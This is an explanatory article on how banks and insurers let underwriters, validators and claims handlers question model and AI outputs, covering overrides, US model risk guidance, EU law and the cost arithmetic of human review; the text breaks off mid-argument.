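# How banks and insurers enable staff to question AI outputs

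## What it means to question a model's output in a bank or insurer

Banks and insurers use models to score borrowers, price policies, assess claims and estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. A model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate. Its output is the score, recommendation, risk figure or text it returns for one case or one portfolio. Some models are statistical formulas of a kind lenders have relied on for decades, while others are machine-learning models, which derive their rule from past data.

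Every model simplifies, so every model is wrong about some cases. Firms test their models before using them, but in the April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators accept that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. Catching the remaining errors falls to staff, such as the loan officer, claims handler or risk analyst who looks at a number and thinks it cannot be right. Whether that doubt changes anything depends on what the person knows, what she stands to lose by speaking up, and whether anyone with authority will listen.

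### One loan application

Suppose a nurse applies for a mortgage while she is on parental leave. The bank's model uses her income over the past six months, her debts and her repayment history to estimate a 7% probability of default, the chance that she fails to repay as agreed over the coming year. The bank's limit is 4%, so the software recommends refusal. An underwriter, the employee who judges whether the bank should take on the risk, then finds a letter from the hospital saying that she will return to full pay in ten weeks, information the model has no input for.

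The figures are hypothetical, but the situation occurs in practice. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin studied German lenders for *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025). One bank adviser told the researchers he would never have thought a couple on parental leave could get a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process the application by hand.

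Unlike the nurse's application, many never reach a member of staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes four possible results of automated loan approval in *Retail Lending* (2021): automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. Generally, only the recommendations go to staff, and most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic. HIIG describes a similar traffic-light system in which green applications are approved, red ones are refused and yellow ones go to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no say over clear cases. When a bank sets the cut-offs between these categories, it therefore also decides much about who can question its model. Cost gives banks a reason to limit how many applications reach staff, and the OCC observes that many managers prefer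 to process as many as possible automatically.

The underwriter can accept the model's recommendation and refuse the loan. She can override it, which means departing from the output in this one case, and approve the loan with her reasons on record. She can also report that the model seems wrong about a whole class of borrowers, those whose income has dropped for a few months but will recover. She can both override and report, and probably should.

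### Overriding an output and challenging a model

An override settles one case but leaves the model unchanged, so the next parent on leave gets the same 7%. A model challenge is an objection to the model itself, whether to its data, its assumptions or how the bank uses it. How a bank uses a model deserves as much suspicion as the model's mathematics. In a bulletin since withdrawn, the OCC (1997) reported that examiners had found banks applying scoring models to products, applicants and regions they were not developed for.

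Overriding a decision and challenging the model need different evidence. The hospital's letter is enough to justify an override, but it proves very little about the model. Perhaps parents on leave do default more often, because some of them never return to work. To find out, somebody has to compare predicted and actual defaults among past borrowers who were on leave when they applied. If the model predicted that 7% of 400 such borrowers would default and only 12 (3%) did, the comparison would support the underwriter's challenge. She is unlikely to have the data, time or authority to run it herself.

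Lenders distinguish overrides by direction. For credit scores where a higher number means a safer borrower, the OCC defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who scores below the cut-off, and a high-side override as declining one who scores above it. The low-side override rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approves, so a bank that approves 40 out of 1,000 such applicants has a rate of 4%. The nurse's loan would add one to those 40 approvals.

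Staff can override a model's inputs as well as its outputs, and the European guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) distinguish between the two. Our underwriter could replace the nurse's leave income with her contractual salary and run the model again, or she could leave the 7% unchanged and approve the loan anyway. A changed input is easier to miss afterwards because the new score looks like any other. The CBB, Bahrain's central bank, requires banks to monitor both kinds of override, name the people who approve them and track the outcomes of those cases separately.

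Tracking overrides lets a bank use them to challenge the model. If twelve underwriters each approve a parent on leave whom the model wrongly rejected, and nobody counts these overrides, the bank makes twelve good loans but keeps using the faulty model. The CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires the teams that develop and validate a model to find out why staff override it and whether a weakness in the model is the cause. If the overrides are frequent and material, the bank must recalibrate or replace the model.

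Fairness is another reason for reviewing the model or the lending policy when the same doubt recurs. An underwriter who makes an exception for the nurse owes the same exception to the next applicant with the same letter, but she may never see that applicant's file. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) raises this concern. In it, the urban planning scholar Dan Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender's overrides had favoured applicants who were not from minorities.

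### The people who have to hear the doubt

In this story the underwriter is the model user. The US Federal Reserve expects that business managers may question a model's methods or assumptions, particularly when its results are unexpected. The underwriter's report goes first to the model owner, the manager responsible for the model's purpose, performance and repair. Somebody still has to do this job, although the 2026 US guidance no longer uses the term "model owner", as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

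The owner has reasons to hope that the underwriter is wrong, because a repair costs money and a fault may reflect badly on whoever commissioned the model. So a validator who did not build the model tests whether it works as intended and what its limits are. A risk officer, whose pay does not depend on loan volume, can insist on a temporary measure, such as manual review for all applicants on parental leave, until the tests are done. An internal auditor later checks whether this process worked, including whether anyone answered the report and acted on it, but would not normally repeat the validator's tests. The board of directors is ultimately responsible for risk management, but it will hear of the nurse's case only if the problem turns out to be large.

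Most banks arrange these people in three lines of defence. *Corporate governance* (2026), a Basel Committee draft for comment, defines the lines for bank supervisors worldwide. The first line is the business, which owns the risks it takes and includes the underwriter and usually the model owner. The second line is risk management and compliance, which measures and monitors those risks independently of the business and often includes the validators. The third line is internal audit, which assures the board that the other controls work. US supervisors add a standard called "effective challenge", under which the people who question a model should have the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed.

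In principle this arrangement covers everybody, but its record in practice is patchier. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, concedes in its *3 Lines Model* (2023) that problems large and small kept occurring, and that critics periodically judged the arrangement badly designed, badly implemented or both. It also concedes that effort had not always changed how people behaved within and between the lines. The FMSB gives no measurement of these problems, but the industry had little reason to exaggerate its own failings.

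One weakness of the three lines of defence is that they determine who checks whom but do not by themselves give the underwriter an escalation route, a set path for taking a doubt to someone who can correct a decision or stop a model. The Basel Committee wants banks to value frank discussion and the escalation of problems, but its detailed protections concern staff who report illegal, unethical or questionable practices. A default estimate that is four points too high for parents on leave fits that description poorly, if at all.

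### What machine learning changes for the person who doubts

HIIG found that lenders in its study relied mostly on fixed if-then rules, and that adaptive AI was not yet widely used to judge creditworthiness. Some employees did not know which kind they were using. If the software uses if-then rules, an underwriter can ask to see the one that refuses anyone below a certain six-month income, and the person who wrote it can justify it. If it uses a traditional scorecard, the underwriter can see how many points the applicant lost for each characteristic.

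A machine-learning model can count parental leave against a borrower without anyone having written a rule to do so. The effect can arise from a combination of inputs, such as a fall in salary payments together with a new pattern of spending, that happened to accompany default in the training data. With no rule to point to, the underwriter has to infer the cause from how the model behaves. She, or somebody with access to the model, can change one input and see how the score changes, or compare the model's errors across groups of borrowers. This takes more skill than reading a rule, and usually somebody else's help.

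Lenders often fill the gap with explanations, typically a short list of the factors behind a score. Many of these only approximate the model. One common method makes many small changes to the nurse's data, records the score after each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula roughly describes how the model behaves for cases close to hers, but it may leave out the combination of factors that led to her refusal. An underwriter who reads "low recent income" may then think she understands the refusal when she does not. An explanation can also sound sensible when the output is wrong. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the European Central Bank's revised guide to the models that banks use for capital requirements aims to ensure that machine-learning models are adequately explainable.

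Vendors may withhold the code, data or method behind a product, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges, so sometimes even the bank cannot inspect how a model works. The model owner is then in much the same position as the underwriter. The bank can still compare the vendor's scores with what borrowers later did, but working out who made an error may take a while. In Germany, a credit bureau's score feeds into the bank's own traffic-light rating, and HIIG found that no individual or institution had a complete view of the process.

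Generative AI, which produces text on request, creates a different problem because its errors can look credible. Suppose the bank uses it to summarise loan files, and the nurse's summary states that her income fell after she left her job. The sentence is false but reads like a note from a competent colleague, so it gives the underwriter less reason to ask what went into it than a score of 7% would. To catch the error, the underwriter has to open the hospital's letter, which is the work the summary was meant to save. US regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, along with agentic AI, which also takes actions through software tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the regulators' plan to ask for information about banks' use of both.

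### Too much trust, too little, and silence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A claims handler shows this bias when she rejects a claim because the software flagged it as fraud, without opening the attached repair invoice.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than human judgment. For example, a loan officer might go back to his own hunches after one approved borrower defaults, even though the model's record is better than his.

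HIIG warns that not understanding a system can lead employees to accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. HIIG based this on interviews and did not measure how often either happens.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can raise doubts or errors without being punished. It affects whether staff speak up once they have judged that an output may be wrong. In a team that has it, a junior analyst can tell the head of a trading desk that the day's risk figure looks too low and expect an argument but not a bad appraisal. Without it, the underwriter who is right about parents on leave may not tell anyone.

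### Why a high override rate proves nothing by itself

Staff question a model well when they catch its wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 refusals at each of two bank branches, and 50 of each 1,000 are mistakes. Staff at the first branch override 100 refusals and catch 40 of the mistakes. Staff at the second also override 100 but catch only five, the number they could expect from picking files at random. Both branches report an override rate of 10%, but the first made 60 false overrides (overrides of a correct output) and the second made 95. Whether even the first branch's overrides helped the bank depends on how much each kind of error costs.

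A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since the model may be excellent or staff may have learned not to argue with it. Supervisors have attributed high rates to both staff and models. The OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses of scoring models, which blames the bank's staff, whereas the CBUAE treats frequent and material overrides as grounds for replacing the model.

Banks can tell these apart by looking at outcomes. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a wiki entry, sets out European requirements for banks to compare a model's performance before and after overrides, and to correct the use of overrides if they make predictions significantly worse. The bank can check the nurse's case because it will find out whether she pays. But when an underwriter turns away an applicant the model favoured, there is no loan, so nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake.

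### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on how well staff question models, and each has limits. Written rules show what supervisors and legislators ask for, but a bank can comply on paper without changing what its staff do. Theory can explain when an override is worth making and why a sensible employee might still keep quiet, but not how many employees do. Experiments can show that a particular explanation or incentive changes people's decisions, though usually on simplified tasks with little at stake. Lending records capture real decisions about real money but omit doubts that nobody voiced. Staff can describe those doubts in surveys and interviews, though they may not admit everything. Reports of failures often give the fullest account of who knew what, but they are a biased sample because investigators seldom write up cases where somebody spoke up in time. Accounts of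 reform often come from the institution that carried it out. Much of this evidence also concerns older statistical models or rule-based software, so its lessons about authority and fear apply to machine learning more reliably than its lessons about how to spot an error.

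## What supervisors and laws require of the people who challenge

US bank supervisors wrote the best-known rules on who should question a model, mostly for model validators. The rules treat an underwriter who doubts a model's output only as a source of useful comments. European lawmakers focused first on the employee who uses the output. How much support that employee gets therefore depends on where she works and what kind of software produced the output.

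### Effective challenge in the United States

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the model risk guidance that had applied since 2011. Bankers call the old text SR 11-7 and the new one SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's reference numbers. Effective challenge is central to both. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies it to a model's whole life, from development to monitoring.

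Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing together. If a validator proves that the model overstates defaults among parents on leave, but the head of mortgages can ignore her because she lacks standing, the bank may keep using the faulty model.

Our underwriter probably meets none of the conditions for effective challenge. She knows the files, but she can't test the model, she works for the business that uses it, and she has no authority to change it. The agencies welcome her comments, but her doubts count as effective challenge only once someone with the skills and rank pursues them.

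### What the 2011 text asked for

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC named three conditions for effective challenge: incentives, competence and influence. They said that incentives are stronger when challengers are separate from the developers and when pay and corporate culture support challenge. They also said that influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and the backing of senior management.

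They said banks could tie validators' pay and appraisals directly to the quality of their work and to how critical and unbiased it was. They also said validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, and that the person they report to should be senior enough to make sure problems get fixed promptly.

The two agencies suggested checking for influence by looking for cases where validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. This is a good test, because a validation team that has prompted no changes in five years either works with exceptionally good modellers or has no influence.

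In the 2011 text, the agencies were wary of challenge from users. They thought healthy questioning by business managers could force developers to justify their assumptions, but warned that users may not bother if the model barely affects their results, or if they expect a change to be expensive or to hurt their business line. Users also tend to stay quiet about errors in their favour. For example, a lending team that earns bonuses on volume may never mention that a model approves bad borrowers, though it will complain if the model refuses good ones. The agencies therefore told banks to examine the motives behind users' input and also to seek criticism from people outside the business line.

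By that logic, a validator should ask what the underwriter's branch gains from lending to parents on leave. The branch may well gain more loans. The underwriter could still be right, but that incentive is a reason to check her claim against repayment data.

### What the agencies kept and what they dropped

Two of the old conditions remain almost unchanged, with competence now called expertise and influence now called standing and influence. Incentives were narrowed to independence, which is a loss because independence removes a reason to stay quiet without rewarding anyone for speaking up. A validator who reports to nobody in the lending business may still get no larger bonus for raising awkward findings.

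The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), identifies the other changes that matter most to challengers. The agencies put less emphasis on separate reporting lines and no longer discuss in detail either pay or the explicit authority to challenge developers. They write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. They still warn of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models, but leave the remedy to the bank.

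Orrick calls the new text's treatment of independence a notable shift, but the change may be smaller than it looks. The 2011 guidance already said that independence was not an end in itself and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. The new text takes that idea further and drops most of the supporting detail.

The removal of the guidance on overrides got less attention from commentators but may matter more to front-line staff. In 2011 the agencies treated every override as a sign that the model had a limit or was not working as intended. They told banks to examine the reasons, track how overridden cases turned out, and suspect a problem with the model if overrides were frequent or consistently improved on its output. This analysis could combine twelve separate exceptions for parents on leave into one case against the model, and the UAE's central bank requires something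 similar. The 2026 text has no such passage. Banks may still do the analysis as part of comparing outputs with outcomes, but an underwriter can no longer cite guidance that tells banks to track overrides.

The agencies also softened what they expect of a bank after a successful challenge. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank whose validators found significant deficiencies was supposed to stop using the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints until it had resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was supposed to reject the model. Under the 2026 guidance, corrective action "may be warranted" and banks "generally consider" adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose performance falls well outside expectations, so a validator who wants to stop a launch has less guidance to cite.

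In the revision, the agencies kept the passage encouraging business managers to question surprising results but cut the warning about their motives. The new text presents users such as underwriters more favorably, but gives banks less reason to seek criticism from people with no stake in lending volumes.

### How far the new guidance reaches

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. According to Orrick, the comparable figure under the old guidance was $1 billion. SR 26-2 may still be relevant to smaller banks that use many or complex models, or that do business outside traditional community banking.

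The agencies say in the guidance that even a very large bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner cannot fault a bank for its validators' lack of standing without showing that it led to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, which is much easier to show after a loss.

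The definition of a model has also narrowed to complex quantitative methods. It now excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The if-then rules of HIIG's German lenders are probably software of this kind. If a US bank refused the nurse under a fixed rule about six-month income, the guidance on effective challenge might not apply to the refusal, even though the rule could be as wrong as a model.

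Conventional machine-learning models remain in scope. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider them novel and rapidly evolving, and they tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance for these systems.

### The promised questions about AI

ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the industry welcomed the request for information that the agencies had promised. The request was still a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources. Those sources said that examiners were already asking banks about human oversight and "kill switches" in routine examinations, but were not prescribing anything.

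The joint request had probably still not appeared by mid-November. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes the regulatory background at that point without mentioning the request, though this omission is not conclusive. The FDIC did publish a separate request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

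On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework focuses mostly on generative and agentic systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) that a human reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, modify, pause or halt what a system does. The OCC also warns that oversight may fail when reviewers have to approve too many cases or have too little time to step in.

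Capacity is the interesting addition. If a bank asks an underwriter to approve 200 AI-written loan summaries in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough time to read the hospital's letter and compare it with the summary. Even if she is an expert with full authority to reject a summary, she may miss almost every error. The April guidance contains no comparable warning for staff who work with ordinary credit scores, although they can run out of time just as easily.

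Lawyers disagree about how firm the OCC's language is. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, in the National Law Review, says the reviewer "must" have these powers and that merely clicking a button to approve will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the wording largely permissive and quotes many examples of "may" and "could". Mayer Brown's reading is safer because the OCC created no new expectations and told examiners that banks need not assess themselves against the framework.

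The framework does contain one idea that could help an employee who doubts an AI system. The OCC suggests that a bank write down in testable terms what a system may do alone and when it must stop for review or escalation. According to Mayer Brown, a bank may then treat anything outside those limits as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. An employee who notices that an agent has changed a customer's repayment plan would only have to show that the agent had no authority to change it, not that the new plan was bad.

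Examiners can also use the framework to rank systems by how much harm they could do. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives the OCC's examples, which put real-time credit decisions in the top, "critical" tier and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. This ranking makes sense if the underwriter actually reviews the output, but if she just accepts it, the two systems are much the same.

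State supervisors' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, also published an AI framework in September 2026. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and their examiners may now use the framework's questions, document lists and risk tiers.

### Room for judgement, or weaker backing

People who welcome the April change argue that the old guidance came to be applied more strictly than intended. The law firm Davis Polk notes that many saw the 2011 text as too prescriptive yet unclear in places, and that examiners long treated it as if it were law. One sign of this is that the OCC felt it had to tell community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

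This complaint relates to challenge as well as cost, because a validator who spends months documenting harmless models has less time to question the mortgage model. Under SR 26-2, a bank can monitor immaterial models lightly and concentrate its experts on models whose errors would do harm. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also says AI is changing fast enough to require adaptable guidance.

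Critics worry about what the agencies left open. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points to AI, especially agentic systems, whose risks bankers now have to sort out for themselves. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap separate policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Her argument was about cyber risk, but an examiner who finds a silenced validation team would presumably face the same limits.

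The case for flexibility is decent for the bank as a whole, but the critics seem to be right about the individual challenger. A good validator brings her own expertise, but only the bank can give her a fair appraisal, the authority to object and a manager whom the business has to answer. The agencies trimmed their expectations for these supports. Until April she could tell the head of lending that examiners expected them, whereas he can now reply that examiners will not criticise the bank for lacking them.

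It is unknown whether banks will use this freedom to weaken their validators. Some probably will, since Orrick is already suggesting that clients revisit policies built on fixed validation cycles and structural independence. But many banks have spent heavily on validation departments and policies built around the 2011 text, and they may see no reason to dismantle them.

### The overseer in European law

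In the European Union, some of these supports will be legal duties. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess the creditworthiness of individuals, or if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Business loans, motor and home insurance, and software that detects financial fraud fall outside these two categories. So does software that only applies rules written by people, because the Act does not count it as AI. If a bank refused the nurse under a fixed if-then rule, neither the European law on oversight nor the American guidance would apply.

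Article 14 requires the firm that develops a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output in a particular case, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Staff who know about the bias may still fail to resist it, and the Act does not specify how a bank would check whether they do.

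Article 26 requires the lender or insurer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If the bank makes our underwriter the overseer of its mortgage model, she needs the power to set the 7% aside. A bank that lets her add a comment but not change the result would have trouble showing compliance, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No US agency threatens a comparable penalty when a validator lacks standing.

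However, the Act only lets her reverse a refusal. It does not entitle her to an investigation of why the model refuses parents on leave. Banks must monitor how their high-risk systems perform, but they meet this duty under the Act by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law. Her complaint about the model therefore goes back to the three lines of defence and is subject to all their weaknesses.

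Article 4, on AI literacy, applies beyond high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires firms to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough for their job. It is the least settled of the three articles. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have removed this duty from firms and asked governments and the Commission to encourage literacy instead. A bank should therefore check the amended wording before basing its training on the original.

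That amending law, the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review report from that month. The duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a European underwriter cannot rely on Articles 14 and 26, though it is sensible for banks to prepare for them.

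The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, found no significant contradiction between the Act and EU banking law in November 2025. In its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, it already expected lenders that use automated models to understand the models, monitor the quality of their output and deal with problems promptly.

### When accepting a score counts as automation

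Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

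In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected much of the argument that Article 22 hardly concerns lenders because a credit bureau only calculates a score and a bank employee makes the decision (case C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case observed that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is poor.

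The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, they reasoned, the bureau would disclaim the decision and the bank would lack the information to explain it to the applicant.

The ruling is about the bureau's score and does not directly set out what a bank employee must do. But it strongly suggests that an employee's signature is not enough to make a decision human. If an underwriter approves every applicant above the cut-off and refuses everyone below it, the score determines the outcome and she only processes the paperwork. In earlier guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities had similarly asked for meaningful review by somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

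The Court did not say how strongly a bank may rely on a score. A bank's override rate can't settle whether it relies too strongly, because the rate doesn't show how carefully staff reviewed each case. The case files would be better evidence if they showed what the underwriter considered besides the score and that it sometimes changed her mind.

### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the insurers

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) takes an approach similar to the American one. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, covers banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects validation to provide independent and effective challenge, and whoever approves a model to make sure somebody acts on the validators' recommendations.

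Under Britain's senior managers regime, regulators hold individual executives personally responsible for defined parts of a firm, and the PRA expects each bank to make one of them responsible for managing model risk. If validators escalate warnings and nobody acts on them, that executive may have to show that they took reasonable steps. This gives the executive a personal reason to listen. The incentive that the US agencies no longer spell out is similar, but it applies to the person who makes the challenge.

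Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will apply its revised guideline E-23 from May 2027. It will expect banks and insurers to have people independent of the developers review their models, including AI and machine learning models. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would ask financial firms to maintain human oversight and enough skilled staff for the AI they use. Its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency are voluntary.

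In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk duties cover life and health insurance pricing but not other uses, such as motor claims models. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI outside the high-risk category. EIOPA expects insurers to arrange human oversight and train staff in proportion to the risk. A claims handler who doubts a fraud flag therefore has the support of a supervisory opinion rather than the statute a life underwriter will have.

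State regulators oversee American insurers. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which they coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI. It takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it, and more than twenty have done so. The bulletin calls for a written AI programme that sets out who has authority over what, how staff are trained and supervised, and the protocols for escalation. A claims handler at an insurer that follows it should at least be able to look up where to report a doubt. Each insurer decides how quickly anyone must reply.

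## When an override helps the firm, and why staff may still keep quiet

Laws and guidance can give an underwriter the power to reject a model's output, but they do not specify how often she should use it. Any override may correct an error or create one. Simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer does more good than harm, and why a sensible employee may stay silent when the bank would want her to object. The numbers in these examples are illustrative.

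### What a reviewer is worth to the bank

Suppose a model recommends approving 1,000 small personal loans and a reviewer checks them all. A recommendation is wrong if the borrower would go on to default. Each wrong approval costs the bank £5,000 unless she catches it, and each good borrower she turns away costs it £1,000 in lost profit. Over N cases, her review is worth:

N × [p × h × L − (1 − p) × f × C]

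Here p is the model's error rate, h is the share of errors she catches, and L is the loss from an error that nobody catches. The share of correct outputs she overrides is f, and each false override costs C.

Suppose a model recommends 1,000 loans and is wrong about 5% of them, so 50 are bad. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 8% of the correct recommendations. She stops 30 bad loans, which saves the bank £150,000, but she also turns away 76 of the 950 good borrowers, which costs it £76,000. The bank therefore gains £74,000 from her work.

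Now the bank buys a better model that is wrong only 2% of the time. She is as skilled as before, but she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to override by mistake. As a result, her review loses the bank £18,400. It would break even at a model error rate of about 2.6%.

| Cases she reviews | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | False overrides | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
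| All 1,000, model wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 30 | 76 | +£74,000 |
| All 1,000, model wrong 2% of the time | 20 | 12 | 78.4 | −£18,400 |
| The 200 most doubtful, same 2% model | 14 | 8.4 | 14.9 | +£27,120 |

The bank should still want the better model. Without any review, its errors cost £100,000, whereas the old model and the reviewer together cost £176,000. But the bank should now ask the reviewer to check only doubtful applications. If it can pick out 200 that contain 14 of the 20 errors, as assumed in the last row of the table, her work again saves the bank more than it costs.

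The German lenders' traffic lights are based on this logic and send only the yellow cases to an analyst. This works if the bank knows which cases are doubtful. A score near the cut-off is an obvious sign, but the nurse's 7% was well above the 4% limit. Her case was doubtful because of a letter that the model had no input for.

The costs are reversed when the model recommends refusal. An uncaught error then loses the bank a good customer (£1,000), while a false override leads it to lend to someone who defaults (£5,000). With the same h and f, the reviewer breaks even only if 40% of the model's refusals are wrong. That could happen, since lenders refuse many people who would probably have repaid. Still, a bank that judges her by one override rate for both kinds of recommendation is treating two very different jobs as the same.

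### Skill and suspicion

A bank usually can't change h without also changing f, though the formula treats them as independent. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which analyses how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they think they have.

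The standard formulas are d′ = Z(h) − Z(f) for sensitivity and c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)] for the threshold of evidence, where Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Our reviewer has a d′ of 1.66 and a c of 0.58. Her positive c means she wants fairly strong evidence before she overrides.

Suppose she becomes harder to convince but no more skilled, so that her false overrides fall from 8% to 3%. At the same sensitivity (d′), the share of errors she catches falls from 60% to 41%. With the 2% model, her review of all 1,000 loans now gains about £12,000. So a bank that improves its model may need to ask reviewers for stronger evidence before they override it, even in a programme meant to encourage challenge. A training course that only tells staff to trust the model less would lead them to override on weaker evidence. A course that teaches them what the model's errors look like could raise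 d′, which helps at any error rate.

The way software presents its output can also change how much evidence people need to reach a judgment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, and those who also got explanations needed even less. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling whether the theme was there but did not prevent this shift.

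The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, and the threshold was for finding a theme, not an error by the AI. The closest parallel in insurance is probably a claims handler who accepts weaker evidence of fraud after seeing the software's verdict. If her overall accuracy stays the same, her employer may not notice that she now accuses more honest customers. The shift did not occur when people explored the evidence without a recommendation, but each decision then took 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation. An insurer would have to pay for the extra staff time.

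Unfairness is harder to fit into this framework. A default eventually shows that an approval was wrong, but Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can count unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness. Until the bank decides whether it may hold parental leave against an applicant, it can't tell whether an underwriter who objects has caught an error or made one. Measurement is also at an early stage. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (Jakob, 2026) analyzes empirically how people detect discrimination, and presents this as a first step beyond using signal detection only as a concept.

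A bank can't calculate h without knowing which outputs were wrong. One solution is to plant errors among the cases and count how many the reviewer finds.

### The threshold the bank wants and the one it gets

So far we have assumed that the reviewer reports whatever she finds. In a single case, let q be the chance that the model is wrong, given everything she knows. An override saves the bank L if the model is wrong and costs it C if the model is right, so the bank should want one whenever q is above C/(C + L). When the model recommends approving a loan, C is £1,000 for a lost customer and L is £5,000 for an avoided default, which puts the threshold at £1,000/£6,000, or 17%. Because a default costs five times as much as a lost customer, the bank should want her to refuse any loan above that threshold, even if the model is probably right.

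Review lost money with the better model because the share of her overrides that were right fell just below the same threshold. She made about 90 overrides, of which 12 (13%) were right, and the gains from those did not quite cover the losses from the rest.

The reviewer also weighs the blame or credit she will get. Let q be the probability that the model is wrong, b the blame for a false override, g the credit for a right one, and m the blame for following a model that turns out to be wrong. Her expected payoff is q × g − (1 − q) × b if she overrides and −q × m if she follows the model, so overriding is better for her when q exceeds b/(b + g + m).

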